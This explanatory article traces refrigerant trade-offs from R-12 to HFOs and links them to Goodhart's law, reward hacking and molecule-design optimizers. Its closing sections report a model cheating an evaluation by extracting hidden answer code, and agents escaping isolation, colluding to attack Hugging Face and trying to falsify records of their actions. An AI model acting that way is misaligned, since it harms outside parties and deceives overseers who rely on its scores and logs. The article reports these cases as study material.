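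To make the final list, a fluid needed at least a third of the cooling capacity of R-410A, the HFC blend then common in home air conditioners. Most of the 27 were already familiar, including ammonia and propane. Six were new, at least publicly, but none performed especially well. Two of these had about the same efficiency and capacity as propane, and McLinden and colleagues asked why anyone would accept the unknown risks of a new compound instead of using propane.

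### Why a short lifetime usually means some risk of fire

The NIST group found no ideal fluid for small air conditioners. "There are no perfect options for low GWP refrigerants," McLinden told Inside Climate News (*Climate-Friendlier Air Conditioning Chemicals Hard to Find, Study Shows*). Every pure fluid with a low GWP, good efficiency and low toxicity was at least slightly flammable.

Hydroxyl removes a compound from the air by pulling off hydrogen or attacking a double bond, and it is also one of the main radicals that spread a flame. A molecule that reacts easily with it in the atmosphere will therefore often burn too, which is why a short atmospheric lifetime conflicts with low flammability. Replacing hydrogen with fluorine makes a compound harder to ignite but usually makes it last longer in the air.

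The exceptions each had another drawback:

- Carbon dioxide does not burn and has a GWP of 1 by definition, but it needs very high pressures and redesigned equipment.
- R-1225ye(Z) does not burn, but it has only about a quarter of R-410A's cooling capacity. Short exposure did little harm, yet longer exposure to 500 to 1,000 parts per million had toxic effects.
- Trifluoroiodomethane (CF3I) suppresses flames and has a GWP below 1, because ordinary sunlight breaks its carbon-iodine bond. But it raises concerns about toxicity and breaks down too easily inside equipment.

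A two-hour guinea pig test like the one in the 1939 standard could easily have passed R-1225ye(Z). CF3I shows a different weakness in the NIST database search. The search excluded it because it contains iodine, which isn't one of the eight elements in the rule Midgley's group devised before 1930. The researchers later added CF3I by hand because companies were interested in it.

Manufacturers also blend fluids to balance GWP against fire risk. By January 2020 the American refrigerant standard listed 17 nonflammable blends that combined HFOs with R-134a or R-125. The lowest GWP among them was about 540, and 12 were above 1,000. McLinden and Huber estimate that the average GWP of refrigerants would have to be below about 265 to meet the Kigali target, even with no growth in use. Adding more HFO lowers a blend's GWP but brings back the risk of fire. Another blend, R-466A, uses CF3I to prevent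 burning, but its commercial success may depend on additives to keep the CF3I from breaking down.

Other computer searches have had similar results. *Tradeoffs and Compatibilities of Chemical Properties in CpHqFrOs System* screened compounds made only from carbon, hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, with limits on heat of combustion, heat of vaporization, boiling point and global warming potential. Eight molecules passed. Four were known refrigerants, one of which can decompose under certain conditions. Another had an estimated boiling point of −7 °C but actually boils at 32 to 34 °C. The last three were ketenes, which tend to be very reactive. Unstable compounds could pass because the screening set no limit on stability.

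Safety rules now allow wider use of slightly flammable refrigerants, which eases this trade-off. Designers can limit how much refrigerant a machine holds so that a leak can't fill a room with a flammable mixture. Manufacturers using R-12's replacements have to take leaks seriously again, after worrying much less about them with R-12.

### Ozone and refrigerant rules in 2026

The ozone layer is recovering slowly. WMO (2026), the World Meteorological Organization's latest ozone bulletin, ranks the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, the hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million tons for 1990 to 2010. One mild year is weak evidence of recovery, because weather strongly affects the hole's size.

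Falling chlorine levels are better evidence. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025), the excess of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica has fallen by about a third since it peaked around 2000. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Antarctic recovery would come about 79 years after the Montreal Protocol, mostly because the gases stay in the atmosphere so long.

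Those dates come from the international ozone assessment of 2022. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists an executive summary for the next assessment and an end-of-2026 release date for the full report. The 2022 assessment also found continuing emissions from factories that use some CFCs and related compounds as ingredients for other chemicals. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that more of these gases escape than scientists had expected.

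Engineers choosing a refrigerant now treat ozone depletion and global warming as basic criteria. *Thermodynamic Performance Analysis and Refrigerant Evaluation of Enhanced Cascade Vapor-Injection Refrigeration Systems*, a 2026 paper on low-temperature machines, considers only fluids that do not harm the ozone layer. It reports that the hydrocarbons have low global warming potential and good heat capacity, but that their flammability limits where people can use them.

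GWP limits depend on cost and politics. In May 2026 the EPA relaxed its rules for new supermarket refrigeration systems, citing rising prices. National Law Review's *EPA Finalizes Targeted Relief from HFC Technology Transitions Rule* (2026) gives the interim GWP limit as 1,400, with the original limits of 150 or 300 returning in 2032. Mondaq's *EPA Finalizes Changes To "Technology Transitions" Provisions Of The AIM Act* (2026) reports that the EPA expected the changes to save $976 million in engineering costs. A change of administration can therefore change whether a fluid meets the limit.

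GWP also does not account for what a refrigerant turns into. R-1234yf has a carbon atom with three fluorine atoms attached, and when the rest of the molecule breaks up in the air, this group survives and ends up in trifluoroacetic acid (TFA). Rain carries TFA into rivers, lakes and groundwater, where it builds up because it breaks down so slowly. R-1234yf has a very low GWP because the gas itself disappears within weeks, and none of the filters in the NIST search measured how long its products would last.

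In 2023 five European countries proposed broad restrictions on persistent fluorine compounds, defined to include both R-1234yf and TFA. Scientists disagree about how much TFA would be harmful, and concentrations in most waters are still low. But unlike the chemists of 1930, they already know that the compound persists, and they can measure it as it accumulates.

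## Why optimizing some properties can worsen the ones left out

The engineers who replaced R-12 kept finding properties that their criteria had missed, first damage to ozone, then warming, and now the persistence of TFA. Computer scientists have studied a general version of this problem because they often build AI systems to maximize a number that rarely captures everything people want. Their work helps explain why a neglected property sometimes stays harmless and sometimes gets much worse.

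### Proxies, side effects, reward hacking and Goodhart's law

A proxy objective is a quantity that someone optimizes in place of what they want. Midgley's group wanted better fuel, but it optimized knock suppression per unit of additive. Everyone makes substitutions like this, and they do no harm as long as increasing the quantity also advances the goal.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues distinguished two ways an objective can go wrong. A side effect is damage to something the objective ignores. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path, but it still delivers the box. Reward hacking means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose. A cleaning robot rewarded for finding no mess might switch off its own vision.

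TEL is a case of side effects. It stopped the knock, as any driver could hear, but it also put lead into the air. In a case of reward hacking, an additive might, for example, have gummed up the bouncing pin, so that the instrument recorded a quiet engine while the cylinder went on knocking. The chemists in Dayton could have caught that by listening, but even a perfect knock meter would not have detected lead in the street. R-12 also actually had the properties its specification required.

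Goodhart's law covers both kinds of failure. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody uses them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe the result as overoptimization: people push a useful metric so far that pushing it further is useless or harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists the four mechanisms they identified:

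- Regressional: the measure matches the goal imperfectly. A basketball team that drafts players on height alone gets tall players, but not the best ones.
- Extremal: optimization reaches unusual cases where the old relationship no longer holds.
- Causal: raising the measure does not raise the goal, though the two usually go together. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be long, so a system rewarded for length produces longer answers that are no better.
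- Adversarial: the system under measurement manipulates the measure.

TEL fits the extremal kind best. Before 1921, the fuels that resisted knock were mostly benzene blends, alcohol and gasoline from certain crude oils. None contained added lead, so among them low knock was a fair sign of a good fuel. Low knock stopped being a fair sign when the search moved on to compounds of heavy metals.

### Russell's claim about the remaining variables

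In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell considered a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls. He wrote that the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that the result may be very bad if people care about one of those variables.

Optimization pushes a neglected variable to an extreme only if changing that variable improves the score. Suppose a driverless car is told only to reach the airport as fast as possible. It would accept any amount of discomfort for the passenger and danger to pedestrians to save a few seconds, because neither counts in the objective. The car's color is also left out of the objective, but it stays the same because repainting the car would not save any time.

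*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, adds that extreme side effects are most likely when the objective itself calls for an unusual result. If an AI system has to make as many widgets as possible, it benefits from taking over the world's widget industry. If it only has to make 15, an efficient factory seems to be enough.

The damage a system can do also depends on how much it controls. A robot that controls one room can only ruin what is in that room. In a longer excerpt from his comment, published by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Russell predicts that a sufficiently capable system will acquire physical and computational resources because they help with its task.

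### Ten units to divide between two goods

A small example shows how a proxy can help at first and then do harm. Suppose people have ten units of some resource and divide them between two goods, so that a + b = 10. The value of the result is

V = ln a + ln b

Because of the logarithms, each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. Suppose an optimizer earns reward only for a.

| a | b | Value |
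|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Between a = 2 and a = 5, the reward and the value rise together, so anyone checking the results would think the reward was well chosen. At the start, a gains value at a rate of 0.5 per unit, while b loses it at only 0.125. At a = 9, the rates are 0.11 and 1, so moving a little more of the resource from b to a does nine times as much harm as good. The last step in the table raises the reward by less than 1 percent and lowers the value by about 2.3, which is more than all the earlier gains combined.

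Nothing in the reward is hostile to b. It falls because it is the only place to get more a.

### The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this result. They describe the world by L attributes, all of which a person values, and a robot whose reward depends on fewer than L of them. They assume that:

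- more of any attribute is better for the person;
- the attributes compete for a limited capacity, so each uses up some of it;
- the robot keeps raising its reward toward the highest level it can reach;
- each attribute has a minimum that it cannot fall below.

Under these assumptions, if the robot's changes settle down, every unrewarded attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed capacity to raise a rewarded attribute, so it would not have finished optimizing. This result makes Russell's claim exact, but only for attributes that compete with the rewarded ones.

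The main theorem gives the condition under which reaching a minimum is disastrous. It concerns the set of all feasible states worth at least u, where u is any level of value, however low. If this set is compact (roughly, it has a limit in every direction and includes its own edges) for every u, then optimizing any incomplete reward eventually pushes the value down to u or below, provided that an unrewarded attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, a robot can optimize at least one incomplete reward without this guaranteed loss.

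Compactness means, loosely, that no amount of one attribute can make up for unlimited losses of another. The usual reason is diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition holds if value and capacity used both add up across attributes, the capacity needed for an extra unit never shrinks to zero, and the value gained per unit of capacity keeps falling toward zero. The ten-unit example meets these conditions. If its value were 2a + b instead, every unit moved from b to a would increase the total, and leaving b out of the reward would do no harm.

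The minimum allowed value of b matters just as much. If b can't fall below 3, the optimizer ends at a = 7 with a value of 3.04, which is better than the 2.77 it started with. A firm limit on a neglected property can therefore prevent a disaster even if the reward doesn't include that property.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a website that recommends content. Its designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. In their simulation, rewarding any two of these raised the total value at first but eventually left it below its starting level. The loss is moderate. The best possible total is 20, with all four at 5, while maximizing the sum of only two brings each of them to about 7.1 and the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1. The neglected attributes stop at zero because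 lowering them further would not let the other two rise further.

The theorem also describes where optimization ends, without estimating how soon the harm begins. In the ten-unit example, an optimizer that stops at a = 6 has done a lot of good and almost no damage.

### Picking the best item from a list

Unlike the robot in the theorem, a chemist who tests existing compounds and picks the one that scores best can't keep trading one attribute for another, because each compound's properties are fixed. The harm from that choice depends on how the score and the property left out of it vary together across the compounds.

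Suppose each candidate has a score and a hidden harm, both measured in standard deviations from the average. (A standard deviation is a common measure of spread; about two-thirds of values in a normal, bell-shaped distribution lie within one of the average.) If the two are jointly normal with correlation r, then

expected harm of the winner = r × expected score of the winner

The best of 100 candidates scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million about 4.9.

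| Correlation r | Winner's expected harm, 100 candidates | Winner's expected harm, 1 million candidates |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.25 below average | 2.43 below average |
| 0 | Average | Average |
| 0.5 | 1.25 above average | 2.43 above average |

If the property being optimized is uncorrelated with harm, the top-scoring candidate is no more harmful on average than one drawn at random, however long the list. With a correlation of 0.5 and 100 candidates, the top scorer is typically more harmful than most of the others, but not extremely so. Making the list 10,000 times longer only about doubles the expected harm. But even with 100 candidates, the top scorer has about a 20 percent chance of being more than two standard deviations above average in harm, compared with 2 percent for a random candidate.

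Screening can still make people worse off if the harm matters enough. Suppose a candidate's value is its score minus k times its harm. The top scorer's expected value is then (1 − kr) times its expected score. At r = 0.5, picking the top scorer does better than picking at random only if k is less than 2. At k = 3, the top scorer out of 100 has an expected value 1.25 below average.

Nobody has measured r for antiknock agents or refrigerants, but it was probably positive in both searches. Heavier elements tended to suppress knock better and to be more poisonous. The specification for refrigerants favored methane-based compounds with no hydrogen, which are hard to burn but also last a long time in the air.

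The rest of the harm came from scale. Total harm is the harm per unit multiplied by the number of units used, and a high score also affects how many units people use. Diethyl telluride may have been quite poisonous, but it smelled too bad to sell, so it never reached millions of cars, as TEL did. A product with only average hidden harm per unit could do similar damage if enough people used it.

### When large errors are common

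The normal distribution makes very large values extremely rare. Several researchers have asked what happens without that assumption, using a model in which the measured score M is the true goal G plus a discrepancy ξ:

M = G + ξ

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the discrepancy between the score and the goal is normally distributed. The result changes if the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that huge values are rare but far less rare than in a normal distribution. For example, if one of a thousand thermometers is broken and reads 900 degrees, anyone using them to find the hottest place will choose the broken one. If the discrepancy has a heavier tail than the goal, higher scores among the top candidates can go with lower values of the goal.

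Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended this work to cases where the goal and the discrepancy depend on each other. If both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the expected goal keeps rising in proportion to the score. They also constructed a case where the discrepancy is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is low. In that case, the expected goal falls toward zero, its minimum, as the required score rises. In one version, doubling the required score cuts the expected goal to about a quarter.

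*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the same progression, in which further optimization goes from useful to useless to harmful as the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's. The tail consists of cases that rarely occur, so a modest test may contain none of them. Majka and El-Mhamdi recommend studying how common heavy tails are in real applications.

These results apply when the error inflates the score. If a hidden harm is unrelated to the score, the winner is on average no worse than a random candidate, even when the harm has a heavy tail, but a random candidate may still be harmful enough to matter. The concentration that kills half of a group of rats is 380 times as high for R-12 as for ammonia, and differences of this size don't fit a bell curve.

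### Adding more criteria

The most obvious remedy is to reward or require whatever the objective left out, as refrigerant engineers did with ozone and then warming. This clearly helps with the added properties, but the theorem still applies if even one attribute is missing. If the ten-unit example includes a third good, c, and the objective rewards only a and b, the optimizer can reach a = b = 4.995 and c = 0.01. The resulting value is −1.39, compared with 3.61 for equal shares.

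A new criterion can also be slightly wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines rewards that give some credit for an instrumental goal, which is useful only because it leads to what people want. In its example, reaching the final goal earns a large reward M, and each step spent at an intermediate goal earns M/20. After reaching the final goal, the system must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If that takes 1,000 steps, going for the final goal earns only about M/1,000 a step, a fiftieth of what the system gets by staying at the intermediate goal, so it stays there and never delivers what the designer wanted. Quiet engines were an intermediate goal of this kind for Kettering, who wanted better mileage.

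Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several imperfect metrics of the same goal. If four metrics have independent errors of equal size, averaging them cuts the variance of the error to a quarter. A candidate would then be less likely to win through luck or mismeasurement. Averaging would not help if all the metrics left out the same property, just as ten excellent measures of knock would have given no information about lead in children's blood.

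### Penalizing side effects

Designers could instead penalize any change to the environment, so that they don't have to name every vase in advance, but Amodei and colleagues explain why such a penalty is hard to specify. Penalizing any difference from the starting state would lead a robot to resist changes that people make. Comparing the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing avoids this, but doing nothing is not always safe, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box. The penalty also depends on how the designer describes the world. A spinning fan counts as constantly changing if the description tracks the position of its blades, and as unchanging if it doesn't.

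Another idea is to limit a system's influence. Amodei and colleagues discuss penalizing empowerment, which measures how much information a system's actions carry about its future state. But a button that cuts power to a million homes counts as only one bit of influence, because the system can either press it or not. The penalty could even lead a robot to smash a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

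CFCs would have been a hard test for an impact penalty. By the early 1970s, R-12 made up about one part in 10 billion of the air. A penalty based on the change in the atmosphere's composition would have been close to zero. Only someone who already knew about the chlorine cycle would have given that change a large weight.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot in their model must hold every unrewarded attribute constant, any gain in a suitably chosen reward is a real gain. But they admit that it is difficult to protect a large and unknown set of attributes. The rule can also prevent improvements. In the ten-unit example, if b has to stay at 8, a has to stay at 2, so the robot can't move to the better equal split.

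### Stopping early

If optimizing a proxy helps at first and harms only later, the designer can try to stop in time. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this pattern in small simulated worlds, such as grids that a system learns to cross by trial and error. They chose a true reward at random, mixed it with a second random reward to create proxies of varying accuracy, and optimized each proxy harder and harder. The true reward rose at first and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments, so overoptimization was common in these worlds but far from inevitable.

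They explain the drop with geometry, which a walk across a field can illustrate. Suppose the designer wants a walker to go north, but the proxy rewards going east-northeast, 67.5 degrees away from north. At first, every step takes the walker a little farther north. Then the walker reaches a wall running from northwest to southeast. Moving southeast along the wall still earns some proxy reward, so the walker does that and ends up farther south. In the simulations, limits on what the system can do act as the walls.

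Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for when to stop. The designer estimates the largest possible angle θ between the proxy and the true reward, and stops when

proxy gain per unit of change in behavior < sin θ × size of the proxy reward

In the field, if the size of the reward is 1 and θ is 67.5 degrees, the limit is 0.92. Each meter in open ground earns 1, so the walker continues. Each meter along the wall earns only 0.38, so the walker stops before losing any ground.

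The rule prevented a drop in every experiment, but it reduced the reward by an average of 10 to 44 percent, depending on the type and size of the world. The field example shows why the loss is so large. If the wall had run due north, sliding along it would have taken the walker in exactly the right direction and earned 0.38 a meter. The rule would still have stopped the walker, because it uses the size of the possible error and not its direction.

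The designer also needs a correct estimate of the angle θ. If the true reward is farther from the proxy than the estimate allows, the rule may permit as much harm as having no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ by checking some results against expert judgment. This can work when the experts know what to look for, but it would have been difficult in 1930, when nobody knew that chlorine could destroy ozone.

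### Conservative optimization

A cautious designer can also change what the system optimizes. Karwowski and colleagues show how to choose the behavior that does best under the worst true reward within the angle θ of the proxy. In effect, the system is rewarded for moving in the direction of the proxy and penalized for moving to either side. With a proxy of size 1, the penalty is proportional to tan θ, which is 0.18 at 10 degrees and 2.4 at 67.5, and grows without limit as θ approaches 90. A designer who knows less about the true reward has to use a larger θ, which restricts the system more.

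Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell conclude that if the robot might destroy any amount of an unrewarded attribute for a tiny gain in a rewarded one, the best guaranteed outcome comes from switching it off immediately. A chemist who assumed the worst about every unmeasured property would likewise reject every new compound and leave households with ammonia and methyl chloride as refrigerants.

Satisficing is a milder form of caution, in which a system accepts a result that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) notes that the idea comes from a suspicion that side effects often result from extreme optimization. A target of 15 widgets seems much safer than a demand for as many as possible. But *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out a problem with one natural way to write such a target. If v is the number of widgets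 and the system loses (v − 15)² points for missing the target, then

expected score = −(variance of v) − (average of v − 15)²

A factory that makes 15 widgets on average, with a standard deviation of 2, still has an expected score of −4. The system can raise that score by making production steadier, for instance by building spare capacity, taking control of its suppliers or removing people who might interfere. So a modest target doesn't guarantee modest behavior. How far the system can go depends on its power, and a controller that can only adjust one machine's speed has few ways to cause trouble.

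### Changing the objective along the way

Designers can change an objective over time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model so that a person can check the results at regular intervals and either change the reward or switch the robot off. At each check, the person rewards the attributes that currently matter most. In the ten-unit example, the person rewards a at the start, when an extra unit is worth four times as much as the unit of b it replaces, and stops when the two units are worth the same. With more attributes, this method improves the result but may not reach the best one. If the person instead rewards both the attribute that currently matters most and the one that matters least at each check, and the robot holds all the others constant, the process converges on the best possible state, because the robot can keep moving capacity to where it does more good.

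Both methods need a robot that doesn't waste resources, works slowly compared with the time between checks, and never obstructs a change to its reward. The person must also know how much every attribute currently matters, including those getting worse. For leaded gasoline, this knowledge came decades late. For CFCs, even a prompt check would have left a long delay, because gas already in the air stays there for decades.

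## What AI optimizers do when the score is narrow

Midgley's group had to make a compound before they could score it. Drug researchers can now use one program to generate molecules and another to predict how well each would work, so a search can score thousands of compounds that nobody has made. These programs optimize an explicit score, which makes them a good test of the theory. Language models that carry out tasks on a computer are harder to study, because nobody knows exactly what they learned to pursue in training. Researchers can still compare each model's score with the actions that produced it.

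### How a program designs a molecule

Medina and Janet (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models*, describe the design loop of REINVENT4, an open-source program:

1. A neural network trained on known drug-like molecules proposes new ones, writing each as a line of text. Ethanol, for example, is CCO.
2. Other models predict the properties of each molecule, such as how strongly it blocks a certain protein, and the program combines the predictions into one score.
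3. The program adjusts the network to make it more likely to propose molecules like the high scorers, and the cycle starts again.

The adjustment moves the network toward a target:

log P_target(x) = log P_original(x) + S(x)

Here P_original(x) is the probability that the network would have proposed molecule x before the search began, and S(x) is the score. Including the original probability keeps the search close to chemically plausible molecules. The score is a geometric mean of the predicted properties, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1. A molecule with values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.43, well below the ordinary average of 0.63, so a molecule can't easily score well if it does poorly on any property the score includes.

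A high-scoring molecule can disappoint for two reasons. The predictor may be wrong about it, and when a search exploits such errors, that is reward hacking, even though the program does not intend to cheat. Or the prediction may be right, but the molecule falls apart in water or is too hard to make, and the score did not include those properties.

### Three predictors that should have agreed

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, drew attention to both problems. They took sets of molecules that chemists had already tested against three proteins, split each set in half, and trained three predictors:

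- one on the first half, to supply the score that the search would maximize;
- one on the same half but with a different random starting point;
- one on the second half.

If the search was finding molecules that worked, all three predictors should have scored them highly. Renz and colleagues ran three search methods ten times on each protein. The score that guided the search kept rising, but the other two lagged behind, and the score from the predictor trained on the second half of the data sometimes fell.

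Some of the winning molecules also had features that would have put off any chemist. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a set of notes on the study, lists reactive groups, nitrogen-fluorine bonds, and long chains of non-carbon atoms that are not feasible to make. The score covered only activity against the protein, so it did not account for these features.

The gap between the predictors' scores turned out to be harder to interpret. In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) repeated the experiment but first set aside a tenth of the molecules to compare the predictors before any search. The scores already differed. For EGFR, a protein that some cancer drugs block, even the molecules that scored highest on the guiding predictor, at 0.5 to 0.6, scored less than 0.2 on the predictor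 trained on the other half. A search could therefore produce the gap by finding ordinary molecules with high scores, without finding strange ones that exploited a flaw.

The predictors were poor because they had little data. The EGFR set had 842 molecules, only 40 of them active, so each half had about 20 examples of the kind of molecule the search was meant to find. When Langevin and colleagues built tasks on which the predictors agreed from the start, the gap did not appear during the search. They caution that search programs may still exploit errors in other cases, and their result does not account for the molecules that were unstable or impossible to make.

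A chemist who trusts the score will be disappointed whether the predictor is inaccurate for all molecules or only for unusual ones. In the first case, the chemist needs better data. In the second, the chemist also has to limit the search to familiar kinds of molecules, where the predictor is accurate.

### Staying where the predictor is reliable

Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025) tested that second remedy in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*. Their program looked for EGFR drugs using three predicted properties: how strongly the molecule blocked the protein, how well it resisted breakdown by the body, and how easily it crossed cell membranes. When the program didn't check whether its predictions were reliable, the predicted values improved, but the molecules were very different from both the training data and known EGFR drugs.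 The predictions no longer had much support, which is why Yoshizawa and colleagues call this reward hacking.

They then added a constraint that gave a molecule a score of zero unless it was similar enough to at least one molecule in each predictor's training data. They measured similarity as the number of structural features two molecules share, divided by the number found in at least one of them, so 30 shared features out of 50 gives 0.6. If the minimum similarities for the three predictors are too high, no molecule may satisfy them all. The researchers therefore had a second program repeat the search with different minimums, looking for a combination that was strict but still allowed good scores. It chose 0.66 for blocking the protein, 0.55 for stability in the body and 0.43 for crossing membranes.

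With these limits, the search produced molecules that resembled working drugs. It proposed gefitinib, an approved cancer drug, after the researchers had removed the approved EGFR drugs from the training data. In a harder test they removed 777 molecules, and the search rediscovered several known EGFR inhibitors among them. Laboratory measurements already existed for these inhibitors, so rediscovering them is better evidence than a high prediction. But a search that has to stay near known molecules will tend to rediscover known drugs, and this doesn't show how many of its new proposals would work. The constraint also became harder to satisfy as goals were added, and with 13 properties instead of three, most of the reliability limits ended up low.

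Medina and Janet measured the size of the error more directly. They guided the search with an EGFR predictor trained on 800 molecules, then checked the results with a stronger predictor trained on 36,220. The weaker predictor overestimated activity by an average of about 0.9 units on a logarithmic scale, so the molecules looked roughly eight times as potent as the stronger one estimated. The gap widened during the search because the weaker predictor's score kept rising and the stronger one's did not rise with it.

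Medina and Janet tried two ways of using the predictor's estimate of its uncertainty. One added low uncertainty to the score as another goal. The other left the score alone but made the program learn less from molecules with uncertain predictions. Both narrowed the gap between the two predictors. They report that using uncertainty raised the share of true hits from 0.5 to 0.75 and nearly doubled their number. Nobody had tested the molecules in a laboratory, so a hit counted as true if the stronger model also rated it as active.

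In this EGFR test, though, broadening the objective by adding uncertainty to the score barely changed the numbers of hits and false hits. Having the system learn less from molecules with doubtful scores produced the most hits and the fewest false ones. A designer can therefore reduce reward hacking without finding a better objective, by limiting how much a doubtful score changes the system.

Medina and Janet also ran an artificial test in which they added random errors to a known property, with larger errors for molecules further from the training data. The search drifted back on its own toward molecules with reliable scores, probably because the errors changed from one molecule to the next. A trained predictor makes the same error on molecules of the same kind, so the search can exploit it.

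### Other molecules and materials that scored well

Researchers have found similar problems with the scores from docking programs, which estimate how well a molecule fits a protein by simulating the contact between them. According to *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, a search may attach long, flexible carbon chains to a molecule because they touch more of the protein. The chains inflate the docking score, but they also make the molecule harder to produce and less able to cross membranes, so this is both reward hacking and unscored harm.

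Adding ease of manufacture to the objective helps only as far as the new score is accurate. A common measure, the SA score, uses a molecule's structure to estimate how hard it is to make. *Bidirectional reinforcement learning neural network for constrained molecular design* reports that some high-reward molecules still contained large rings known to be difficult to make. The search had lowered the SA score, but the score was inaccurate for those rings. *Modular Framework for 3D Molecular Generation in Computational Chemistry Applications* describes proposed molecules with exposed boron atoms that water could attack, a weakness that standard scores for ease of manufacture don't penalize.

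The clearest case of reward hacking is in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026), which describes a search for crystals. The reward depended on how a structure's energy compared with that of known competing materials, and it had no upper limit. The program learned to propose structures made of a single element, which earned high rewards without being better materials. The researchers penalized every such structure and withheld the reward wherever there were too few known materials for a fair comparison. These changes closed the loophole, but the researchers had to notice it first. They also warn that their reward shares components with the benchmark they used to judge the results, so some of the improvement they measured is circular.

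| Case | What the search did to the score | Unscored harm |
|---|---|---|
| Long chains in docking | Inflated it | Poor permeability, harder to make |
| Large rings | Exploited an error in the SA score | None reported |
| Exposed boron atoms | No cheating reported | Water can break the molecule down |
| Single-element crystals | Exploited a flaw in the reward | None reported |

Optimizers don't always produce strange molecules. *PMO-Dock* (2026), a benchmark for docking-based searches, reports that a visual check of molecules from every method tested found nothing chemically implausible. Such a check can catch obvious defects, but it can't establish that a molecule is effective or safe, and R-12 would have passed it easily. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of language models used for chemistry, lists toxicity, instability and difficulty of manufacture among the problems a high score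 can hide.

### Three answers to how capable GPT-5.6 Sol is

Language models can also find ways around a test. In June, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The model's result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating runs.

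| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting the cheating as success credits the model with solving problems that it avoided. Counting it as failure may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of them honestly if it had tried. Discarding the runs with cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the confidence interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of what the model can do.

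This is reward hacking, and METR did not report damage to anything outside the tasks. The result also shows that once a system has learned to get around a score, people can no longer use that score to judge how capable the system is. But METR tested a finished model, so its result can't show whether training on narrow scores caused the cheating. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

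OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Developers can add a penalty for cheating to the training objective, but it can only apply to cheating that somebody detects. METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working, because such training could teach the model to hide its intentions. METR also says it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

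### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of AI agents (language models that can take actions on a computer), the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

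A setup mistake made many of the agents' tasks impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for a general way to fool the automated scorer instead. The investigators concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked, and less at stealing answers. The agents had already found a way to produce the correct answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions. A stricter test can discourage cheating, but it can also lead a persistent system to look for ways around the added check.

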